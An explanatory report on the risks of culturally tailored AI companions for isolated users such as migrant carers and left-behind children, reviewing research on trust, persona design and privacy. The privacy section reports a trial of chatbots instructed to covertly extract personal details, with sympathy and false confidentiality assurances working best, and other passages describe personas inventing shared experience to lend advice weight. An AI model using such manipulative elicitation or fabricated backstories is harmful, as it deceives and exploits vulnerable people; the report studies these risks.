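# Risks of Culturally Tailored AI Companions for Vulnerable Users

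## What a culturally tailored AI companion is and whom it can endanger

An AI companion is a conversational AI system built or used for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship, comfort or romance. A culturally tailored companion matches the user's culture in its language, background and manner. Companions can be phone apps, features of larger chatbots, robots or toys. The main concern is for users with few other people to turn to, especially children living apart from their parents and adults working far from home.

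Some products exist only for companionship. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj et al., 2025) names Replika, DreamGF and Candy AI, and describes the type as a digital entity that simulates emotionally engaging interaction as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. A general-purpose chatbot also becomes an AI companion once a person keeps coming back to it as a friend. General chatbots increasingly offer personal and relationship advice, though they start fewer conversations than dedicated companions do, according to *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), a UNICEF interview about Firmino's research on more than 100 companions.

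A companion's persona is the name, voice, backstory and manner that its makers set it to maintain. Cultural tailoring means fitting that persona to a user's language, dialect, customs, religion or family roles. It differs from ordinary personalisation, which fits a system to one person's tastes and history, although most tailored companions would do both. The reason for tailoring is that a companion designed for one culture can sound cold or rude in another, even when every word is correct. Chavan and colleagues contrast Japan and Korea, where speakers often favour formality, hierarchy and indirect phrasing, with the Netherlands and the United States, where they tend to be blunter and less formal.

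### How a companion is assembled

In an invented case, Wati, a 26-year-old from Banyumas in Central Java, lives in a flat in Taipei, where she looks after her employer's elderly father. An app on her phone offers her a companion called Mbak Rini, who speaks the Banyumas dialect and plays the part of an older sister (*mbak* in Javanese). Mbak Rini is software with four parts: a language model, a page of standing instructions, a memory, and an app that gives her a voice.

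The language model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Systematizing LLM Persona Design* (Sun and Wu, 2025), a survey of how developers build AI characters, reports that interactive story characters, romantic partners and virtual idols are all built on language models. The model lets the app write fluently, whether it is producing a joke, a recipe or an explanation of a payslip.

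To do any of that in the Banyumas dialect, the model must have been trained on enough text in the dialect, and far less is written in a regional dialect than in English or standard Indonesian. The developer may need to collect more from native speakers. High test scores give little assurance that the model handles the dialect well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, observe that researchers run most evaluations in English only, which may lead people to overestimate what the systems can do in other languages. A model can also state false things with confidence, an error known as hallucination. Firmino says technical improvements can reduce this error but not eliminate it. So Mbak Rini may sound just like someone from home and still be wrong about a medicine. The model needs only Wati's messages from her, though most services send those messages to a company's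 servers before she gets a reply.

Without further instructions, the model would answer as a general assistant. A system prompt gives it a particular character. This is ordinary text that the developer writes once and the software places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. Mbak Rini's might be a page long. She is 34, comes from a village near Purwokerto, and is now back home with two children after six years abroad as a carer. She calls Wati *dhik* (younger sibling), asks whether she has eaten, keeps track of the fasting month, and teases more than she lectures.

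Much of the cultural tailoring happens on that page. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon to make the same model talk like a Filipino aunt or a Sichuanese grandfather, provided the model handles the language. To pick the right page for Wati, the company has to learn her origin, language, age and perhaps religion. It can ask her at sign-up or guess some of this from her phone's settings. A user can also tailor a general chatbot herself by telling it to talk to her like an older sister from Banyumas.

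Instructions alone may not hold a character steady for months. Sun and Wu call the problem persona drift: over a long series of conversations the character's identity slips. They discuss it for romantic companions, but an invented sister has the same technical needs, since she too must stay one recognisable person in a long one-to-one relationship. They describe several remedies:

- RoleLLM, a research framework, trains the model on material generated from a character description, so that the character sits in the model's own parameters and no longer depends on the prompt alone.
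- Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce handles the emotional side of a reply separately from the intellectual side, and uses a numerical "empathy vector" to keep replies consistent with the persona.
- Persona Vectors, a method from the AI company Anthropic, finds directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to character traits, which lets engineers watch for drift and correct it while the system runs.

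The third part is memory. A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations and can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so developers store information outside it. In the romantic companions that Sun and Wu describe, software saves past dialogues, preferences and events in a database, retrieves the entries relevant to the current conversation, and passes them to the model with the user's new message. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Another component estimates the user's current mood and combines that estimate with the history to shape the reply.

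Suppose Wati mentions on Tuesday that her son has an exam on Friday and that her employer keeps her passport in a locked drawer. The software stores both facts in the same database. On Friday evening it looks up the exam, and Mbak Rini asks how the boy did. This database lookup looks like affection to Wati. Memory does more than any other part of the software to make talking to a chatbot feel like a relationship, and it requires storing the most intimate data: names, health, money, quarrels, plans, and the days when she was too tired to go on.

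The last part is the interface that Wati sees and hears. It could be plain text or a synthetic voice with the right accent. Sun and Wu describe speech systems that users can interrupt and that murmur agreement while the user talks, with the tone of voice matched to an animated face. According to Firmino and Vosloo, companion apps already send texts and voice notes unprompted, share "selfies", join live audio calls and describe their own emotions. Users can set a character's skin tone, eye colour, hair and temperament, and can buy it virtual flowers, chocolates or cars. Each of these features requires access to the microphone, permission to send notifications or a means of payment.

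The four parts work together every time Wati writes. At eleven at night she types that her back hurts and the old man would not let her sleep. The software combines her message with the standing instructions, the most recent messages and a few retrieved memories, perhaps that she hurt her back in March. The model writes a reply in dialect, the voice system speaks it, and the software adds the new complaint to its record of her life, all within a few seconds.

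An AI companion can also be built into a toy. Sun and Wu's classification includes physical companion robots and devices as well as virtual characters. A plush animal that talks like a big brother from the next village would suit a five-year-old better than an app, because it requires no reading. Its microphone would also pick up what the child's grandparents say nearby.

### What makes a user vulnerable

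A vulnerable user is a person whose age, isolation, legal status, language or dependence on others makes harm more likely or harder to escape. Vulnerability in this sense depends on a person's situation, not her character. Wati could use the same app at much lower risk at home in Banyumas, where her two real sisters live down the road. When she moves to Taipei, she loses the people who would have told her that an investment sounded odd or that a pain needed a doctor.

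Her isolation makes a mistake more likely, and her dependence on her employer and her legal status make it harder to undo. Her wages, her bed and her permission to stay in the country may all depend on one household, so bad advice about confronting her employer could make her lose all three. If she fears for her permit, she may not report a fraud or complain about an app. If she cannot read Chinese, helpline posters, bank scam warnings and clinic leaflets are of little use to her, and she relies mainly on a companion that speaks her dialect to understand the place where she lives.

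Age makes children vulnerable in some of the same ways. Firmino says research finds children more likely than adults to treat chatbots as human, and cites a study in which children told a friendly-looking robot more about their mental health than they told an adult. Children are also dependent by law and in practice. A nine-year-old does not choose her guardian, and usually cannot move out, change schools or pay for a counsellor.

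Under the situational definition, many migrant workers are not vulnerable users. A person can stop being one when she finds a friend or a better employer, and somebody with a good job and a large family can become one after a bereavement or a move. The definition therefore addresses a possible objection that calling whole groups vulnerable is condescending, since people who cross a border alone and support a family from abroad are often unusually capable.

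### How many people live in these situations

The best-documented group of separated children is China's left-behind children, who stay in their home area while one or both parents work elsewhere. The official total, from the 2020 census, is 66.9 million, which was still the current figure when *China renews efforts to assist migrant and left-behind minors* (Li, 2026) reported on a government circular about these children. Caixin's *Rural China Suffers a Teen Mental Health Crisis* (2025) gives a much smaller figure of about 10.9 million for 2022, but it counts only rural children under 18 who are in compulsory education and whose parents work away from home for at least six months.

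The two figures measure different things. Jia's *Part I of Wei Jiayu* reproduces a talk by Wei, the head of a Beijing charity for migrants' children, who says that education statistics cover only left-behind children in rural areas. The census-based total covers more than 40 million children in villages and about 25 million in towns and cities, including those too young or too old for compulsory schooling. (Li describes all 66.9 million as living in rural hometowns, which does not fit this breakdown.) The education ministry's count fell from slightly over 20 million in 2015 to just over 10 million in 2022, but Wei warns against treating this as the full picture. Some of the children had joined their parents in the cities, and others may have moved to schools in towns, where the ministry no longer counted them.

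According to Wei, nearly half of the left-behind children in villages live with neither parent, often with grandparents or other relatives. That makes about 20 million children as of 2020, and it is probably the most useful number for the question of companions. China also had 71 million migrant children in the 2020 census, meaning children who had themselves moved, and Wei says that nearly half of them were living apart from one or both parents. Better numbers may follow, since the circular that Li describes ordered local authorities to check their lists of both groups against school, health and police records by September 2026, with home visits where information was missing.

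Migrant workers are the other main group. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, counted 167.7 million international migrants in the labour force of their destination countries in 2022, over 30 million more than in 2013, according to UN News' *Migrant workers ‘indispensable’ to global economic growth* (2024). They made up 4.7 per cent of all workers, and about 64.9 million of them were women. Live-in carers such as Wati are only part of this total, which covers every kind of work.

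Many more people migrate inside their own country. China's statistics bureau counted 301.15 million migrant workers in 2025, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *Income of China's Migrant Workers Continues to Grow in 2025* (2026). That total includes people who work close to home. The bureau's 2024 survey, reprinted in 大国人口's *2024年农民工监测调查报告* (2025), divides 299.73 million migrant workers into 121.02 million local workers and 178.71 million who had left their home area. Of those who had left, 68.4 million had crossed into another province, where the local speech may be hard to follow and a visit home can take days. Unlike Wati, they have no employer who can have them deported, but they too are far from their families. So are workers on ships or at remote mines who never appear in a migration count.

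All these totals count people in situations where vulnerability is common, but not all of those people are vulnerable, and fewer still use companions. Figures on use come mostly from elsewhere. Firmino and Vosloo cite a 2024 survey in which seven in ten American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used at least one generative AI tool. Boredom was a reason for 42 per cent, 18 per cent had asked for personal advice, and 15 per cent had sought companionship. They also cite a 2023 finding that half of Japanese teenagers wanted AI to offer emotional support, and a 2025 ranking that placed a companion app among the 20 apps children used most worldwide. The surveys are old for this market, and the American and Japanese teenagers in them mostly lived with a parent. The figures therefore can't show whether a child in a Hunan village with a phone and an absent mother would use a companion more than those teenagers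 did, or would have no access to one.

### What such companions offer, and what they put at risk

A fair case for tailored companions starts from the alternatives a person actually has. Mbak Rini is a poor substitute for a close friend, but Wati may not have a close friend available at eleven at night. Her mother is asleep, her one acquaintance in the city has to get up early, and the helpline operates in Mandarin.

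The most obvious advantage is availability. Chavan and colleagues note that emotional AI systems are available around the clock, and that users often find them more patient and more consistently available than people. They should also be cheaper. Once a company has built a companion, each further conversation costs it little, whereas an hour of counselling takes an hour of a trained person's time, and a counsellor in Taipei who speaks the Banyumas dialect would be hard to find. Shame can also make an app easier to confide in than a person. A worker who tells a fellow villager that she cannot cope may expect her family to hear about it within the week, but an app has no connection to her village. A boy who thinks that crying is weakness may confide only in a listener who will never meet his classmates.

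People often find it easiest to describe pain, fear or grief in the language they grew up with. A companion that handles Wati's home language well could help her describe her symptoms to a doctor, understand a clause in her contract or rehearse asking for a day off. A generic English-speaking assistant would help her less, and one with the manners of another culture might put her off altogether. Researchers can test whether a shared dialect also makes her trust the answers more than she should.

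Chavan and colleagues see potential in emotional AI to support mental well-being and reduce loneliness. Their position paper, which researchers wrote together at a week-long spring school, offers informed argument rather than trial evidence. They also point out that a listener that is always available, always affirms and seldom disagrees appeals most to people who want relief from isolation, and may delay their search for human help. The effect therefore depends largely on what the companion replaces. Wati has probably gained something if she would otherwise have talked to nobody that night, but she may have lost something if she would have rung one of her real sisters. The app's makers have a commercial reason to prefer that she did not ring.

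Users in her position face three main harms. She can lose her privacy, because the details that make an older-sister persona convincing are stored in a company's database and on a phone that her employer might pick up. She can develop over-reliance, which means trusting or depending on the system more than its reliability or her own interests warrant, whether for comfort or for a choice on which her health, safety, freedom or livelihood depends. Fraudsters can also build the same patient, familiar persona to win her trust and then take her savings.

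## Whether sharing a user's language and culture increases trust

The worry about a companion like Mbak Rini assumes that the Banyumas dialect makes the software feel like family to Wati, so she trusts it as she would trust family. It also assumes that this trust leads her to follow its advice and tell it things she would keep from a stranger. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) offers a psychological basis for these assumptions. Users judge a chatbot largely by how fluently it writes and how socially present it seems, and humanlike language draws social responses from them that "bypass critical evaluation". By this reasoning, users should scrutinize a companion that talks like someone from home even less than an ordinary chatbot.

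Cultural tailoring combines language access, surface style and a kinship role, which may have different effects. Language access is whether the user can understand the system and make herself understood. Surface style is the dialect, slang or accent the system uses to say something she would have understood anyway. The kinship role is the relation the persona claims to her, such as older sister or fellow villager. Mbak Rini has all three, while most experiments vary only one. Their participants were mainly patients, students, health workers and members of online survey panels. None of the studies set out to recruit migrant carers or left-behind children.

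### Dialect and slang

The most direct test of surface style is *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025), which recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Of these, 498 spoke African American English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation used mainly by Black Americans, and 487 used Queer slang. Each person watched two short videos designed to show how much viewers miss, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick. They then answered hard questions about details such as the colour of a woman's watch.

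For each question, an AI agent offered a suggestion, and the participant could use it or work out the answer alone. The agent wrote in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other, and the researchers varied the order. They measured reliance as the share of suggestions a participant accepted. To discourage participants from accepting suggestions without thinking, the researchers promised points for accepting right suggestions and refusing wrong ones, but they never counted the points.

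Participants saw only the friendly, moderately confident wording around the suggested answer and never the answer, so they had little besides the agent's manner to go on. The researchers had prepared these phrases beforehand with language models, and kept a dialect or slang phrase only if at least four of five checkers recognised the variety. Their statistics cover the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 users of Queer slang who noticed which variety the agent was using.

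Speakers of African American English relied slightly more on an agent that used standard English than on one that spoke like them, the opposite of what Basoah and colleagues had predicted. The difference was 0.12 on Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores; researchers usually call 0.2 small. Users of Queer slang also relied slightly more on the standard English agent, but that difference was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.08, *p* = 0.09). The paper's abstract reports greater reliance on the standard English agent in both groups, but the results support that only for speakers of African American English.

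| Measure | Speakers of African American English | Users of Queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher for standard English (0.12) | No significant difference (0.08) |
| Trust | Higher for standard English (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard English (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (0.21) | Lower with standard English (0.245) |
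| Sense of social presence | No significant difference | Higher for Queer slang (0.23) |
| Preferred agent | Standard English (0.44) | No significant difference |

Using African American English did not make the agent feel more present to people who speak it. Using queer slang did make the agent feel more present to people who use that slang, but they neither trusted it more nor accepted more of its suggestions. A system can therefore feel more like company without becoming more persuasive, at least in interactions lasting a few minutes.

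The participants' comments suggest why. Some enjoyed the familiar speech, and one said the agent's answers "felt more like me talking". Others called it unnatural or mocking, and one disliked the idea of a non-Black programmer making an AI talk that way. Several expected a computer to use standard English, which they associated with competence. One thought the dialect agent did not know how to speak proper English, a prejudice that speakers of the dialect also face. Users who speak other regional dialects may have learned at school to rank their own speech below the standard language.

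This study is stronger than most because it measured what people did as well as what they said, but its conditions were very different from Wati's. Each exchange was a single suggestion in a video quiz, which gives people little reason to want a sisterly companion. The quiz questions were in standard English, which all the participants could read comfortably, so the fair comparison for Wati would be between a companion that uses Banyumas dialect and one that uses standard Indonesian. A comparison with a companion that uses Chinese would mostly test whether she understood it.

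Other studies of the same dialect suggest modest benefits. *Finding A Voice* (2025) tested chatbots with African American dialect and voices and found some improvement, particularly from the accent. However, participants rated the speech as less clear as the amount of dialect increased, and they still preferred standard English. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans wanted at least the option of a chatbot that used the dialect, and on average disagreed that the model-written versions were offensive or mocking. This is consistent with the quiz results, since people can want the option of hearing their own dialect without being more likely to believe a chatbot that uses it.

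### Seeming human and being trusted

Dialect is one of many cues that might make software seem like a person. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such cues lead to trust. First, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Almost 68 per cent found it somewhat or completely humanlike. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated its human-likeness at an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. When asked what had made it seem human or not, people mostly mentioned how the conversation flowed, whether it understood their point of view and how fast it replied. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or a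 soul.

The second experiment had 2,400 participants, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. It tested four versions of the chatbot, made by switching two sets of features on or off independently. One set covered presentation: a human emoji and a locally suitable first name, informal language, and replies of varying speed and length. The other covered sociability: warmth, empathy, personal follow-up questions and adaptation to the user's style. Most of these features would also appear in a page of instructions for Mbak Rini.

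People rated the chatbot about 0.39 points more humanlike on the five-point scale with both sets switched on than with both off. They did not rate it as more competent or intelligent.

The researchers then measured trust with a game. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any part of them to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the AI decided how much to return. Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. They sent almost the same amount to the most and the least humanlike versions (*d* = 0.002), and further tests ruled out a difference of *d* = 0.2 or more. However, they engaged more with the more humanlike chatbot, sending it more messages (*d* = 0.25).

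Results in some countries differed from this average. Humanlike design increased Brazilians' stated trust, their wish to use the system again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but low sociability reduced all three. Only about 100 people in each country saw each version, too few to detect small effects, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. The differences are a reason to test a tailored companion on its intended users, but they do not establish that Brazilians are more at risk than Japanese users.

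The experiment also tested human-likeness rather than cultural fit, since every version spoke the participant's language. Indonesia was included only in the first study, and China was in neither because users there could not access the model. The model dates from August 2024, and companies can now use far more advanced ones in companions. Participants talked about food for only a few minutes, so the experiment cannot show what happens after three months of conversations about homesickness. The finding on engagement still matters for isolated users, because if human-likeness keeps people talking without changing their trust, trust has more time to grow in other ways.

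Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *COMPANIONSIM*, used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot displayed a particular companionship behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings, describing its own past or claiming a relationship with the user. In the cross-country part of the study, 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria each rated ten conversations as outside observers. Companionship behaviours made the chatbot seem slightly less likeable and humanlike. They also lowered both kinds of trust that the study measured, which were willingness to rely on the chatbot for information and willingness to be emotionally open with it.

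Reactions to these behaviours did not differ significantly between the four countries, but Indian and Nigerian raters trusted the chatbots more than American raters did, whether or not the chatbots behaved like companions. A migrant from either country might therefore trust even a chatbot with no cultural tailoring more than it deserves. However, the raters were English speakers reading other people's invented conversations, and a term of endearment that looks insincere on the page may feel different to the lonely person who receives it.

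### Trust and acting on advice

Trust matters for safety mainly because it can influence what people do. In the quiz by Basoah and colleagues, participants who trusted an agent more tended to accept more of its suggestions, but the correlations were weak. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made a decision, talked to an AI that steered them away from expert opinion, and decided again. The experiment varied how warm the AI was and how closely it tailored its argument to the person's context. In every condition, between 38 and 44 per cent of participants switched from approving to rejecting. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted who would change their decision, and that association was barely statistically significant.

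This agrees with the trust game, where warmth and a local name did not change perceived competence. It also suggests how cultural tailoring could make a companion less safe. Wati may not follow bad advice about a medicine just because the companion has a warm manner. But she might follow it if the companion has correctly answered her questions about remittance fees, bus routes and her payslip, because those answers give her good reason to think it competent, and she has little way of telling which subjects it is unreliable on.

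The little evidence on children suggests the same. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) surveyed and interviewed Chinese middle-school students, most of whom trusted chatbots highly. The students used them overwhelmingly for schoolwork, and one said that if the chatbot contradicted an answer they were unsure of, "I'll definitely believe it." Yet several distrusted humanlike framing. One even objected to a question about whether the chatbot "tries its best", and others found chatbots too compliant to be worth confiding in. These students were older than many left-behind children, and a child who talks to a plush toy because her mother is away may want something else from it.

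What leads people to disclose personal information may differ from what leads them to rely on advice, since a person can tell a sympathetic listener everything and still ignore its advice. Researchers have tested disclosure in separate experiments.

### Sister, doctor or colleague

A chatbot that claims to be a user's sister might affect them more than one that only shares their accent, because people have obligations to a sister and a history with her. The study closest to this idea is very small. In *Applying the Persona of User's Family Member and the Doctor*, Hwang, Shin and colleagues (2020) built three health chatbots for eleven South Koreans with metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that raises the risk of heart disease and diabetes. One chatbot was neutral, one imitated a real member of the patient's family, and one imitated the patient's own doctor. The family chatbot used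 the relative's photograph and a style drawn from at least 100 turns of their actual conversation. All three gave nearly the same advice about diet, exercise, medication, alcohol and smoking.

Patients felt closest to the family version and trusted the doctor version most, and both scored above the neutral chatbot on closeness and trust. One patient said the imitation of her daughter was less annoying than the others "because we are in a close relationship and I love her". Closeness to the family version was also strongly associated with accepting the system. This suggests that a chatbot could influence people without seeming to be an expert, because they may resent its reminders less when it imitates a relative.

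The numbers deserve little weight. Eleven people each rated all three chatbots, but the reported statistics match an analysis that treats the 33 ratings as coming from 33 different people. The personas also copied real people whom the patients already loved or respected, whereas Mbak Rini is a stranger to her users, even though her title means "sister".

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) gave 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan, India, the same health content in four voices: a neutral one, descriptions of what other ASHAs usually do, first-person stories from fellow ASHAs, and formal messages from the health department. ASHAs are community health workers, typically women with a high-school education, whom the health system recruits from the communities they serve.

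The workers liked the story-based version best and often trusted it even when its advice was wrong. They liked the health department's voice least, but its official tone made them pause, cross-check and resist advice that seemed inconsistent. The difference grew in ambiguous situations, where official guidance conflicted with actual conditions. The study tested both right and wrong advice, so it could separate ordinary trust from over-reliance, which most of the other experiments could not.

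Mbak Rini's backstory as a former carer abroad has the same form as those peer stories. It lets her present advice as experience by telling Wati what she did when an employer withheld a day off, although this never happened. The ASHAs gave too much credit to a colleague's voice despite having training and supervisors. Wati has neither, but a study of 61 workers judging set scenarios cannot establish how large the effect would be for her.

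Other evidence on roles is harder to interpret. *Frictionless Love* (2026) sorted 8,207 interactions with AI companions into ten roles and found that trust-oriented talk was especially common with "therapists" and "caretakers". People who already want to confide may choose those roles, so the pattern does not show that a role produces trust. Anthis and colleagues, by contrast, found that a chatbot's claim to a relationship with the user lowered every rating. Those claims were romantic, with a chatbot calling the user "my darling" in the middle of an ordinary question. The raters also had not chosen the character, so the finding may not apply to users who choose a companion in the role of, for example, an older sister.

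### Being understood at all

Many people can comfortably use a chatbot only if it works in their own language. In *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) designed a WhatsApp chatbot about menstruation for young women in Lahore, Pakistan, where shame and the lack of sex education leave them with few people to ask. They designed it with the help of 30 college students. It drew on answers from a gynaecologist and handled Roman Urdu, which is Urdu in Latin letters, the way most people there type it. Thirteen women aged 18 to 22 then used it for two weeks, and ten of them wrote in Roman Urdu or mixed Urdu with English.

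Participants asked the chatbot about matters that had not come up in the group workshops, including fertility, discharge and urinary infections. Urdu verbs can show whether the speaker is male or female, and the model happened to use a feminine form for itself, which nobody had planned. One woman, whose religious and social norms discourage discussing such matters with unrelated men, had been hesitant because she did not know whether she was addressing a man. She relaxed once she saw the feminine verb ending.

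Familiar language did not make these women gullible. Several checked answers on Google or against what relatives and doctors had told them, and one asked her sister before passing on advice about a painkiller. But one participant checked a single answer, found that it matched, and concluded that the others would be right too. Wati could do the same, and she is less likely to be corrected because her sisters are in another country. The researchers monitored the conversations and saw no harmful answers, so the trial could not show whether anyone would have caught a dangerous one.

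The chatbot also used its users' language without always understanding their culture. Many people in Pakistan class foods and medicines as "hot" or "cold" according to their supposed effect on the body. When a user asked whether her dental medicine was "warm" and had therefore caused bleeding, the chatbot took the word literally and answered no. This was medically correct but did not address what she meant. A user may assume that a system that writes as she does also shares this background knowledge, and may not notice when it does not.

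There is too little evidence from Africa to draw firm conclusions. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (Lebese and Tsibolane, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of mental-health chatbots and found only one in an African setting. A quarter of the studies attempted any cultural adaptation, and most of the chatbots worked only in English. Lebese and Tsibolane argue that users soon abandon translated systems that ignore local idioms and beliefs, and they cite a Thai chatbot for older people that gained trust by including Buddhist principles. If they are right, adaptation works partly by keeping people using the chatbot, which can be useful in a health service but becomes a risk when the product profits from users' attention.

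"African culture" is too broad a category to tailor to. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) surveyed people from just over half of Africa's countries and found that they combined ideas of community, interdependence and individual freedom in different ways when they thought about trusting AI. The questionnaire was in English and most respondents had links to one of two events, so the survey leaves out people who would most need a companion in another language.

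### When tailoring goes wrong

A tailored persona can misrepresent a culture or be wrong for the individual user. Basoah and colleagues had GPT-4 produce Queer slang by imitating well-known entertainers, including the drag performer RuPaul. The slang was fluent, but about 7 per cent of participants' comments called it exaggerated and about 5 per cent called it disrespectful. One participant pointed out that even people who use the slang do not talk like that constantly. A developer who asks a model for "a Javanese older sister" takes a similar shortcut and may get a stereotype. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of AI writing tools among Black users, links such reactions to authenticity. Its participants also cared who or what was behind the system, a concern that better grammar cannot resolve.

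Chatbots can also fail users by guessing their identity wrongly. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop in a large city on the American West Coast with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino participants aged 18 to 24. Participants tried ChatGPT on problems such as parental pressure and social anxiety, often found its advice generic, and then designed alternatives. When an international student from Asia described burnout tied to her parents' sacrifices, ChatGPT recommended self-care and treated her as an immigrant building a new life. Another participant noted that advice to open up to a friend assumes a culture where mental health is easy to discuss.

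They proposed that a chatbot ask about a person's background instead of guessing. They sketched a questionnaire covering ethnicity, immigration history, household dynamics and beliefs, and were largely willing to fill it in. An Indonesian carer who is Catholic would likewise prefer to be asked her religion once than to be asked about fasting for a month because the chatbot assumed she was Muslim. But better tailoring then requires her to disclose more sensitive information.

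Some of these young adults also wanted an AI in the role of an Asian American, Christian or queer therapist, but rejected one that posed as a friend or relative. They were a small group of regular chatbot users in one city, and people with fewer friends might choose differently. Cultural detail may also matter less to some users than to designers, since domestic workers have valued validation over it. A crude persona can accidentally help a user by reminding her that she is talking to a product, but not if she had nowhere else to go and leaves thinking that help isn't meant for people like her.

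### How far tailoring is a risk factor in itself

Tailoring is a risk factor in itself only if it makes harm more likely for the same person using an otherwise identical companion. Current evidence does not show this for surface style. The best behavioural test found that people relied slightly less on a system that used a familiar dialect. Making a chatbot more humanlike also did not raise average trust. A rule against regional accents or local slang would therefore be hard to justify, and it would make companions worse for people who are most at ease with them.

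Users must be able to understand a companion before it can help or harm them. A version in Wati's dialect gives her medical and legal information that she could not read in Chinese, but it also exposes her to every fault the companion has and makes it possible for her to over-rely on it. Whether she ends up safer depends on how accurate the answers are and whether she can check them with anyone.

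The evidence for a risk factor is strongest for the kinship or peer role, mainly because of the ASHAs who trusted wrong advice from a voice like their own. That finding comes from one study of 61 people using a work tool, with some support from eleven patients in Korea. The contrary ratings from Anthis and colleagues came from onlookers. Together, this evidence justifies caution about personas that claim shared experience, especially when they give advice on health, money or employers, but not a general claim that cultural familiarity makes people gullible.

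Short experiments may also understate the danger to long-term users, because they average together everyone who tries a companion. People who find its persona false or insulting can delete it, so those who keep using it are more likely to be people the persona suits. A better test would randomly assign migrant workers to one of two versions of the same companion, either a sister who speaks their dialect or a neutral assistant that speaks their national language. Researchers would follow the workers for several months and have both versions give some harmless but wrong advice, to see who acted on it.

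## How companions expose private information

Wati can doubt what Mbak Rini tells her about medicines and still confide in her about a debt, a quarrel with the old man's daughter, or a weekend job that her work permit forbids. Psychologists call sharing such personal information self-disclosure. A friend might repeat what Wati says, but a companion app also records it.

A companion can draw out personal data in conversation, and software can infer more from what the user said. The company can store all of this data, and may share or sell it. A leak may then expose the records to strangers, or someone with power over the user may seize them.

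### What a companion draws out

How much personal information a chatbot gets from users depends heavily on its standing instructions, the same text that holds a companion's persona. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 502 adults, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They made 12 chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three freely available language models, and assigned each participant to one chatbot. Participants chatted about whatever they liked, then answered questions about privacy and trust. They learned only afterwards that some of the chatbots had been instructed to collect information about them.

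One set of instructions simply had the model hold a conversation. The other three, which the researchers call malicious, had it seek personal details. In the direct version, the model asked openly. In the benefit-first version, it dealt with the user's request before asking. In the reciprocal version, it also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured the user of confidentiality. Software then searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to bank details.

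| Instructions | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk | People caught giving false details (40 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Fewest, often close to none | Lower | 3 |
| Direct | Most | Higher | 16 |
| Benefit-first | Most, level with direct | Higher | 17 |
| Reciprocal | In between | Lower | 4 |

The direct and benefit-first chatbots obtained the most personal information, but they also made people wary. Participants showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the benefit-first version. One said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version. People trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and were just as unlikely to say they had given it false information.

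Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the most effective strategy, even though it produced fewer details than the other two. That is reasonable if the collector wants accurate records, because a short true account is more useful than a longer one full of inventions. In the trial, warmth made people less wary of the questions and more honest in their answers. The trial does not show that warmth made them say more, since all three malicious versions asked for personal data about equally often and the warm one got less.

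The largest of the three models obtained more private information than the two small ones. People noticed that it asked for too much, but they didn't rate it as riskier or trust it less. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and companion companies can now use far more capable ones.

A further 50 people saw an optional web form that promised a more personal chatbot in return for their details. Only 12 filled in any of it, and the three who completed every field all gave false information. By contrast, more than 90 per cent of people disclosed something to the two chatbots that drew out the most information. People also told the chatbots stories that no form would have covered. One participant who wanted honeymoon advice revealed that the couple had met at 16 and that her mother still opposed the match.

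Cultural tailoring depends on knowing a user's background. A questionnaire, like the one that participants in Jeon and colleagues' study sketched, at least lets people see that someone is collecting data, so they can skip a question or lie. A companion can learn the same facts over two weeks of friendly conversation without the user deciding to share them.

The trial's participants were unlike Wati in most ways. They chatted in English, most lived in Britain, elsewhere in Europe or the United States, and 59 per cent had full-time jobs. Each had a single session with a stranger's chatbot, whereas Wati uses her companion for months. A one-session study cannot show whether she would grow more open over that time or learn to hold things back.

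Zhan and colleagues also did not test cultural tailoring, which could plausibly help a companion ask direct questions without sounding like an interrogator. For example, it is good manners for an older Javanese woman to ask someone which village she comes from, whose daughter she is, and whether she is going home for the end of the fasting month, though the same questions would seem prying on a form. A shared language may also make shameful subjects easier to raise, as it seemed to for the women in Lahore.

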